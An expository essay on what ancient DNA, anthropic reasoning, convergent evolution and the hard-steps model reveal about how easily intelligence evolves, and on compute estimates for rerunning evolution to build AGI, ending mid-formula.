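Ancient DNA can reveal much weaker selection because it records changes that built up over hundreds of generations. Researchers can't test the intelligence of ancient people, so they use polygenic scores, which estimate a person's likely level of a trait from their DNA.

To build one, researchers compare the genomes of many thousands of living people. For each genetic variant, they estimate how much the trait differs on average with each extra copy. A person's score is the sum

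score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

where *x* is the number of copies the person has of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and *b* is the estimated effect of one copy. For example, suppose that one variant goes with 7 extra days of schooling per copy and another with 3 fewer. Someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 14 − 3 = 11 days from these two variants. Real scores for schooling add up a great many such tiny effects.

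The *b* values are associations found in modern societies, and a variant can be associated with schooling for reasons that have little to do with thinking. It might protect children from an infection that would have kept them home from school. Or it might influence the parents, who also carry it and may provide a more bookish home because of it. Researchers can largely remove this second problem by studying families, because a child inherits one of each parent's two copies at random. Family studies still don't show what the variant would do in a place without schools.

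### Ten thousand years in West Eurasia

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of selection in ancient DNA. It covers 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East who lived within the last 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people.

Migration is the main difficulty. If newcomers with different genes move into a region, its average score can change even though nobody there left more offspring because of the trait. Akbari and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how genetically similar each person was to every other. For each variant they then fitted the equation

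ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *s* × *t* + *g*

Here *p* is how common the variant was in a person's population, *α* is a constant, *t* is when the person lived, and *s* is the strength of selection. The term *g* accounts for genetic similarity between relatives, close or distant, and therefore for changes due to migration and chance. If the date still helps predict how common the variant was once *g* is included, *s* differs from zero. The method assumes that selection was constant, so it can miss variants that selection first favoured and later opposed.

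They used the same correction to test polygenic scores. The score for height shows why the correction is needed. In a simple comparison with dates, the score appeared to have changed enormously, but the change was no longer significant after the correction.

After the correction, the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, the score for years of schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the increase in these scores occurred before about 2,000 years ago. The increases were spread over so many genetic variants that they remained significant until the researchers had removed between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome, depending on the score.

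Akbari and colleagues repeated the test for schooling with *b* values estimated in East Asia, where the history of migration was unrelated to West Eurasia's, and still found the increase. They also found a weaker increase when they used values from family studies. Migration is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Other studies of ancient DNA are less consistent. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports that a score for general cognition rose across 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* finds that such scores stagnated or fell slightly in Europe before farming, and warns that studies of intelligence measure performance in Western education. The evidence for an increase is much stronger for the farming period than for the thousands of years of foraging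 before it.

It is harder to tell what selection favoured. The score for household income rose most, but nobody had a household income in the modern sense 8,000 years ago, so at least some of the variants must have spread because of other effects. Akbari and colleagues split the schooling score into a cognitive part and a part for everything else that keeps people in education, and both rose, with no significant difference between them. They found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume. Many variants that go with more schooling also go with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, and scores for body fat fell by about one standard deviation over the same period. Selection may have acted on how people's bodies handled food and raised the schooling score as a side effect.

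Selection for some kind of learning or planning is also plausible, since farmers have to store seed and prepare for winter. The DNA fits either explanation or a mixture of the two.

### Why test scores and genetic scores can disagree

In modern populations, researchers can count children directly, but the results depend on what they compare the counts with. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, used registers covering Norway's whole population to study men born between 1950 and 1981. Men who scored higher on a cognitive test became fathers later but ended up with more children, mainly because many men in the lowest-scoring group had none. But among men who already had several children, low scorers were more likely to have another.

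This pattern held throughout those three decades, although Norwegians were having fewer children and having them later. Some studies of other industrial societies have found that poorer men are also more often childless.

Akbari and colleagues cite evidence that selection in Iceland has lowered the genetic score for years of schooling over the last century, the opposite of the long-term trend in their ancient DNA. The Norwegian result points the other way, but both results could be true even of a single population.

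One reason is that a test score and a schooling score measure different things. Long education tends to delay parenthood, and contraception makes the delay reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each standard deviation of tested ability raises relative fitness by 0.10 among people with equal schooling, while each standard deviation of schooling lowers it by 0.10 among people of equal ability. If ability and schooling correlate at 0.5, the overall association between ability and fitness is

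0.10 − (0.5 × 0.10) = +0.05

Now suppose that the genetic score correlates at 0.2 with ability and at 0.35 with schooling. Its association with fitness is

(0.2 × 0.10) − (0.35 × 0.10) = −0.015

Able people in this population have more children than average, while people with high genetic scores for schooling have fewer.

The Norwegian result could also arise without any genetic advantage. A serious illness or disability in childhood might lower a man's test score and make him less likely to find a partner. This would create a positive link between scores and fertility, concentrated among the lowest scorers, where Bratsberg and Rogeberg found most of it. Test scores would then predict fertility without changing the next generation's genes, much as the weight of young fairy-wrens predicted their survival.

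The Norwegian study covers only men. Women pass on just as many genes, and a long education may reduce their number of children more than it reduces men's. The timing of births can also affect fitness. In a growing population, people who have their children early contribute a larger share of the genes in later generations than people who have the same number late.

### Inferring ancient selection from recent selection

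People had general intelligence long before farming began. So even if the ancient DNA does show selection for better thinking in the last 10,000 years, it wouldn't follow that the same kind of selection produced general intelligence. Those 10,000 years are only about 0.3% of the time the hominin brain took to triple in size.

The recent rate can't have been typical either. If the score for intelligence tests had risen by 0.74 standard deviations every 10,000 years throughout the growth of the brain, it would have risen by more than 250 standard deviations in total. Akbari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about individual variants. If selection as strong as they found had been constant for tens of thousands of years, far more variants would have become universal in some populations, so it must have changed direction or strengthened recently.

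Polygenic scores also leave out the variants that matter most to older history. If a variant helped build the human brain and spread until everyone had it, it can't explain why one person stays in school longer than another, so it doesn't enter the score. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* gives some evidence of this difference. Its score for general cognition rose over the last 20,000 years, but a language-related score based only on regions of DNA that evolved quickly in early human ancestors stayed level.

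Selection can reverse after a trait has spread, so current selection against the schooling score doesn't show that intelligence was never a target. For example, Akbari and colleagues found that a variant of the gene *TYK2* rose from almost nothing to about 9% of copies of the gene between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. People with two copies of the variant are very vulnerable to tuberculosis. The variant may have protected against some earlier disease and become harmful when tuberculosis spread.

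Schooling and contraception could have reversed the effect of intelligence in a similar way. Foragers who learned quickly didn't delay having children to stay in school, and they couldn't easily limit how many they had. The decline in Iceland also covers only three or four generations. That decline would be evidence against intelligence as an ancient target of selection if ability had lowered fertility among foragers for the same reasons, but those reasons hardly existed before mass education.

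## What can be inferred from human intelligence having evolved at all

Whatever selection favoured, evolution did eventually produce a species that can do science. Moravec and Chalmers took this as a sign that engineers can build human-level intelligence, which here means flexible problem-solving good enough to make science and technology possible. Shulman and Bostrom split the step from evolution to engineers into smaller ones, which gives the argument four premises:

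1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise, and Shulman and Bostrom grant the fourth. The third depends on how good engineers are, which we can't learn from evolution. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard to evolve but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. If foresight makes people better at searching, evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard the problem is for them. (How much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search is a separate question.)

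The second premise is the weak one because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In both scenarios, any civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because the planets where it didn't evolve have nobody on them to notice.

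The bias doesn't affect most traits. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect Earth's animals to lack it, and we would still be here to notice. Bats do have it, so it probably isn't extremely hard. We can't reason about our own intelligence this way, because if it hadn't evolved, we wouldn't be here to notice.

### Two ways to reason from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about how much you can learn from the fact that you exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

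According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. (Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" for the two assumptions combined.) The answers come out as follows:

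| | Before you know your room number | After you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely as tails |
| SIA | Tails 100 times as likely as heads | Heads and tails equally likely |

SSA depends on the share of observers who are in your situation. Everybody has a low room number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails, so seeing a low number raises the probability of heads to 100/101. SIA depends on how many observers are in your situation. You start out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because a hundred times as many people exist in that case, and the low room number exactly cancels this out, which returns the probability of heads to 1/2.

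Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Our existence therefore doesn't favour either scenario. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence makes the easy scenario 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, because that many times more planets would have observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

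However, SIA fits best with intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years, rather than with the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed and have seen no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear this late in their planet's history, and an earlier one might have settled Earth before humans existed.

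Many people are suspicious of SIA because it draws such strong conclusions from so little evidence. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it certainly does. The difficulty with SSA is that the answer seems to depend on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, learning the room number changes nothing.

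Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that comes out close to SSA. They argue that the reference class makes no difference to the conclusions that matter as long as it is large enough for the question. In their analysis, the evidence from our existence is proportional to the probability that at least one observer arises somewhere:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*

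Here *N* is the number of suitable planets and *p* is the chance that any one of them produces observers. Suppose *N* is a million. If *p* is one in a thousand, observers are almost certain to arise somewhere, and a higher *p* makes hardly any difference. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance that they arise anywhere is about one in a thousand. So our existence is evidence against values of *p* far below 1/*N*, but it hardly helps distinguish between values above that.

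By this reasoning, the scenario in which intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is believable only if the universe contains roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. Some cosmologists think the universe is infinite, and if it is, our existence is no evidence against that scenario.

The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire rejects the idea that our existence is uninformative. His objection, described in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), concerns the origin of life. The usual reasoning gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, because we already know it exists. Whitmire replies that we should use the probability that life on Earth had before it began, which was higher if life starts easily. This is right about Earth, but nobody picked out Earth in advance. If we would have called any successful planet "Earth", the relevant probability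 is that of success on at least one planet, which Brewer and colleagues calculate.

### What octopuses, crows and elephants add

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should expect our own ancestors to have evolved whatever intelligence requires, however improbable that was. But our existence didn't require any other lineage to become clever, so convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is much better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

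The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Octopuses evolved a larger nervous system for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with good memories, visual communication and tool use. The human lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

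We can use invented numbers to illustrate how far such cases should change our minds. Suppose there are three possibilities for where the difficulty lies after simple nervous systems have evolved. For each, we need its probability before looking at other animals and the chance, if that possibility is true, that an inhabited planet would have clever animals outside the observers' own ancestry.

| Where the difficulty lies | Probability before | Chance of other clever animals | Probability after |
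|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20% | 0.9 | 33% |
| Between simple nervous systems and crow-level cognition | 40% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Between crow-level and human-level cognition | 40% | 0.9 | 66% |

Each value in the last column is the starting probability times the chance, divided by the sum of these products, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.544. The evidence nearly rules out the possibility that crow-level cognition is hard to evolve. But it is equally likely under the other two possibilities, which leaves human-level intelligence about twice as likely to be hard to evolve as easy.

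The absence of any other human-level species is evidence that something is hard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of there being no other such species is 0.5 if nothing is hard and 1 otherwise. The probability that nothing is hard then falls from 33% back to its original 20%.

Yet humans may have no rivals because they were the first species to reach this level of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human technology has caused mass extinctions and that people now occupy the niche of dominant tool user. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents others from doing so, most civilisations will have no rivals even if the last stretch is easy. The chance of having no rivals is then close to 1 under all three possibilities, so the probability that nothing is hard stays near 33%.

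The cleverness of other animals may also be of a kind that can't develop into general intelligence. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but nobody could turn its algorithm into a general intelligence. Octopus or crow brains might similarly depend on methods that don't work on a larger scale.

These lineages are also not completely independent, because all of them inherited nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once. Eyes, similarly, evolved separately in many animals but always use light-sensitive proteins and regulatory genes from a common ancestor. Some obscure feature of the early nervous system could have made high intelligence possible in all its descendants, even if that feature was extremely unlikely to evolve.

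Mammals may share a more recent piece of luck, the asteroid that wiped out the large dinosaurs. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites research showing that mammal brains became larger after the impact, as mammals moved into the vacant niches. If mammals needed that accident, then elephants and humans aren't two separate pieces of evidence that intelligence evolves easily. This objection applies less to octopuses, which aren't mammals.

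### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution is another kind of evidence that still counts under SSA. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. On current estimates, Earth will support complex life for about 5.5 billion years in total, and intelligence took about 4.4 billion of those years to evolve. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence depends on biology, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mostly on its star, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar.

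If evolution typically produced intelligence in much less time than a planet stays habitable, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically takes much longer, intelligence never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it usually appears quite late in the habitable period. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far longer than any planet stays habitable.

Carter explained the delay by proposing that some evolutionary changes are hard steps, so improbable that their expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) reports that Carter's first two candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If the second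 was a hard step, the evolution of human-level intelligence was a fluke.

The economist Robin Hanson uses an analogy to show what happens when only successes leave a record. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everybody fails, and you hear only about the rare people who succeed. In those cases, the two easiest locks take about their usual time, but the other three each take roughly 12 to 15 minutes, with about 15 minutes left over. Replacing the hardest lock with one that normally takes a million years would hardly change these times. A very improbable success is about equally likely at any moment in the hour, so its timing doesn't reveal how improbable it was.

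The time left over does reveal something about how many hard locks there were. If a planet has to pass *n* hard steps in order, and we count only planets that succeed within the habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is about

(*t* ÷ *T*)*ⁿ*

For Earth, *t* ÷ *T* is 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, but with a hundred, only about one in five billion would. There could easily have been a few hard steps, but not hundreds, so luck can't have sped up every stage of the evolution of intelligence.

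Shulman and Bostrom also infer that probably no more than one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was recent. The other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million years would be about 0.8% (6 × 6 million ÷ 4.4 billion).

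This is only somewhat encouraging for engineers. If the hard steps were ones such as the genetic code and complex cells, engineers can skip them because they already have computers. But a single hard step is enough to make human intelligence an extremely unlikely accident, and the timing doesn't tell us whether there was one.

The limit also assumes that steps are permanent. If an asteroid can undo a step by wiping out the species that made it, the planets where intelligence evolves will tend to be those that got through the vulnerable stages quickly. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include such setbacks and evolutionary dead ends. If setbacks occur, Carter's original model could underestimate the number of hard steps. Dead ends can make high intelligence rare without leaving any sign in its timing.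 This would happen if most planets quickly evolved a kind of nervous system that can never support high intelligence and that crowds out better ones.

### How rare the fossil dates make us

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues fixed the number of transitions and used fossil dates to estimate how long each one typically takes. In one version there are three transitions: the origin of life, the origin of complex cells, and human language and intelligence. Their prior treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the likelihood of the fossil dates by the probability that all three transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable.

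The estimated probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time was 27% before taking the dates into account and 0.2% after. The probability that the chance is better than one in 10¹² fell from 51% to 6%.

These figures depend heavily on the prior, meaning how much weight the researchers gave each possible waiting time at the start. The dates make very fast transitions unlikely, but they fit a typical wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a billion billion, just as in Hanson's locks. If the prior ruled out typical waits of more than 40 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than one in ten chance of success, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unrealistically low. Still, the dates are better evidence that intelligence needn't be easy than that it is astronomically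 rare.

Finding that a transition happened twice would change the result much more than finding that it happened earlier. Multicellular life seems to have evolved over 40 times, so it can't be extremely improbable. Adopting the self-indication assumption would also reverse the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set that assumption aside because it would equally support any bizarre theory that included enough observers.

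Astronomers may be able to test the hard-steps model. Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, two hard steps would be 200², or 40,000, times as likely to happen on one of them, and we should expect to be orbiting a red dwarf. We don't, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes these planets far less hospitable. Finding that the planets suit complex life would be evidence against the model.

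### Were there any hard steps?

The most detailed challenge comes from Mills, Macalady and colleagues in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People regard these as improbable mainly because each seems to have arisen only once.

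Mills and colleagues suggest that some evolutionary innovations may appear to have happened only once because earlier examples died out without a trace. For instance, plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that they had existed.

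The first lineage to succeed may also fill the available niches, or change the environment so that no other lineage can repeat what it did. For example, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow rise of oxygen. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere reached that reliably only about 400 million years ago. Fire needs even more oxygen. If humans couldn't have evolved during the first 91% of Earth's history, their absence during that time isn't evidence that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

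In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any one of the known transitions could have been waiting for the right conditions. But the major transitions are spaced fairly evenly, and the gaps are about as long as the billion years Earth has left. This pattern is expected if there were hard steps, but would be a remarkable coincidence if the oxygen account were right. He adds that without hard steps, something else has to explain why no civilisation has visibly spread through the universe.

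Oxygen could weaken the case for many hard steps without ruling out one on the way to humans. If oxygen levels first allowed human life 400 million years ago, and the window will close in about a billion years, humans arrived 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%, of the way through it. Among cases where a single hard step happens before the window closes, it would happen that early 29% of the time, so our timing is unremarkable. An easy transition that took a few hundred million years would produce the same timing.

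### Does rarity suggest a side effect?

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence must be improbable because only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that intelligence could still be likely if many paths lead to it, even if each path is unlikely. Mayr's count also treats every species as a separate attempt, although most had no brain, and species that might have reached human-level intelligence later may have lost the chance once humans had done so.

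We would expect a trait that selection favours in many circumstances to evolve repeatedly, as image-forming eyes did perhaps 40 times. Flexible problem-solving at the level of crows and octopuses fits this pattern reasonably well, which is some evidence that selection favours it under a fairly wide range of conditions. But human-level intelligence appeared only once, as far as anyone knows, which is what we would expect if it were a side effect of unusual circumstances.

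Rarity is only weak evidence for a side effect, though. Selection could have favoured general intelligence directly, but only in animals that already had free hands, rich food and companions worth learning from. General intelligence would then be rare because those conditions were rare. A side effect could also be common. If selection for eyesight or body size tended to enlarge the whole brain in every mammal, clever mammals would evolve repeatedly without selection favouring cleverness.

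The distinction would affect how hard it was for language to evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two possibilities. If selection favoured each small improvement in language, as it did with the eye, the ability could have built up steadily. If language instead appeared only when a particular combination of genetic variants came together, and none of them was useful alone, the wait could have been enormous. With 40 such variants that each have two forms, a random combination would be right about once in 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, tries. The first case would give engineers who build improvements one at a time much more reason for optimism. But anyone asking how language evolved must already have it, so we can't tell which case is true from the fact that we can talk.

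Klotz uses the evolutionary record to question whether general intelligence helps species survive. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion. Species that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and studies of the survivors don't list intelligence as an advantage. Klotz cites a finding that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly, and adds that only humans have created threats to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons.

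Klotz acknowledges that comparing living lineages excludes the simple ones that died out, and that 300,000 years is too short a time to judge by. The larger problem for the question of origins is that Klotz measures how long species last, not the relative fitness of individuals. Klotz also accepts that a trait can help individuals and still endanger their species. Selection could therefore have targeted general intelligence even if that intelligence eventually destroys every species that has it.

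If intelligent species tend to die out quickly, few would exist at any one time, so intelligence would also seem to evolve less often than it does. Mills and colleagues argue that the remains of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago would probably be missing or hard to recognise today. They don't suggest that there was one, but their argument makes it less certain that only one intelligent species has evolved on Earth.

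## The argument that engineers who aim at intelligence need far less search

Human-level problem-solving appeared while natural selection was mostly favouring animals that digested food, resisted disease and found mates. If general intelligence was a side effect of that selection, engineers who aim at intelligence can skip most of the work evolution did, which would make AGI easier to build.

Shulman and Bostrom put rough numbers on this argument. They imagine engineers rerunning evolution on computers, with simulated brains in place of animals, and ask whether anyone will have enough computing power to do it. The answer depends on how much computation evolution used and how much of it engineers could avoid.

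### Where evolution's effort went

A lot of selection went into chemistry. Cells needed molecules that store and release energy long before any animal had a brain, whereas engineers can plug a computer into the mains. Shulman and Bostrom also name several inefficiencies that continued after nervous systems appeared, and engineers could avoid most of them fairly easily:

| Inefficiency | What engineers could do instead |
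|---|---|
| Much selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites, which keep evolving too | Leave parasites out |
| Better brains use more energy and mature more slowly, so their owners may have fewer offspring | Score candidates on intelligence alone |
| Many animals die before learning can repay its costs | Give every candidate time to learn |
| Populations get stuck at local optima, designs that any small change makes worse | Tolerate worse designs for a while, or set a smoother series of tests |
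| Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring | Stop trying them |
| The effects of one mutation don't guide the choice of similar ones | Use past results to predict which changes are worth testing |

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how much faster selection can work with a single goal. The hominin brain tripled, a change of about 11 standard deviations, over some 120,000 generations. If a breeder had let only the larger-brained half of each generation reproduce, the selection differential would have been 0.8 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.5, the tripling would have taken 11 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or about 28 generations. No real population has enough genetic variation for that, and the mothers would probably have died in childbirth. But simulated brains don't have to fit through a birth canal, and engineers can add as much variation as they like.

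Engineers who want to select for flexible problem-solving need a good test of it, because even an easy search can fail if the test rewards the wrong things. But flexible problem-solving is harder to measure than a trait like brain size. Shulman and Bostrom point to a 2008 proposal by the AI researcher Shane Legg to start with trivial problems, such as recognising simple patterns, and add harder ones as the candidates improve. The candidates would have to keep solving the easy problems too, so that their abilities stayed general. Legg admitted that nobody knew how well this would work.

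Selecting too strictly can also stall the search, because the population soon consists of close relatives of a few top scorers and has too little variety left. Natural selection was much less strict about intelligence, so some of its apparent waste may have been useful.

### Counting neurons

In artificial evolution, the expensive part is usually testing the candidates. Here that means running their brains, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. Their estimate works as follows:

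1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. This is generous, because most small insects have only a few thousand.
2. Adding all other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly matter, since before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them.
3. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a very simple model and 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one. The most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than that, or about 10¹⁰. More abstract models could take 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple one, so perhaps only 1.
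4. The engineers want to fit a billion years of evolution into one year, so everything has to run a billion times faster than in nature.

The computer would therefore need a speed of

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ operations per second

with the cheapest neurons, and

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second

with the most detailed ones. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The high end is right, but the low end is a thousand times smaller than their own inputs imply, so it is probably a slip.

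Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution would stay out of reach even after a century of progress at the existing rate, and correcting the low end of their estimate slightly strengthens that conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring supercomputers to about 10³¹, which roughly matches the published low end but is only a thousandth of the corrected one.

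The answer then depends on how much computation engineers could save by avoiding evolution's inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom say that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would have put the least computationally demanding version within reach of a 2012 supercomputer, while saving 5 would have made little practical difference.

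### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known use of such an estimate is in Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which compared the computation needed to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with six quantities from biology. TAI is roughly AI that would speed up world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The largest of the six quantities, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons.

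Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra guesses that the average ancestor over that time was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10⁴ operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at once. So

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10²⁵ operations per second

10²⁵ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

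This is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom give a speed that a computer has to sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their range corresponds to totals of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹. The low end is close to Cotra's estimate, even though Shulman and Bostrom counted insects and Cotra counted worms. The high end, which applies if the fine detail of each neuron matters, is ten billion times larger than the low end.

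Cotra didn't expect AI to need this much. The table shows the median estimate for each anchor, using the training methods of 2020, and the probability Cotra gave it:

| Anchor | Operations needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
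| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

One reason for giving evolution low weight was that engineers had already done much better than evolution. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ operations. Animals' nervous systems together perform more than that in a second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

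Cotra also thought engineers could use much smaller populations, since the number of worms in nature depends on how many the environment can feed, not on how many an efficient search requires. Luck also has a large effect on which animals survive, so offspring counts are a noisy measure of ability, and engineers could design cleaner tests.

Even so, Cotra left the anchor at 10⁴¹, partly because the count might be too low. For example, simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

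### Counting molecules

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes this worry much further. Neural activity makes an individual brain cleverer during its lifetime, but it doesn't directly improve the genes that build brains. Those genes improve only because whole organisms live, breed and die in an environment. Neurons therefore have no special status in evolution compared with hearts or even the weather, so a true upper limit should count the organisms and their whole environment, down to the molecules.

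The post assumes 10⁴⁰ atoms, one operation per atom per second and the same 10¹⁶ seconds, and gives a total of 10⁷⁰ operations. But these numbers multiply to only 10⁵⁶. The post's breakdown of the atoms (10²⁸ per person, 10¹⁰ people, and a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment) gives 10⁴⁴ atoms rather than 10⁴⁰, which would raise the total to 10⁶⁰. On these assumptions, counting atoms raises Cotra's figure by 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, rather than the 29 implied by the post's total.

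All of these totals are impractically large, but they measure what it would take to copy evolution in full. Developers who want only intelligence have no reason to simulate organs such as the liver. According to the post, there is also little reason to think AI developers will run into the limit it describes, since human brains already provide a working example to build on.

The objection is more convincing about the environment, because the computer also has to simulate the problems that the brains solve. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* replies that the candidates might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. On Cotra's figures, each worm's nervous system uses 10⁴ operations per second, so a game that used another 10⁴ per worm would double the total. That is enough computation for a very simple game but far too little to simulate a real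 pond.

Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but nobody has evolved human-level intelligence in a simple world, so we don't know how much of nature's complexity the search needs.

### What being a side effect changes

A simple formula shows what the side-effect view does to these estimates:

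cost = *E* × *f* ÷ *p*

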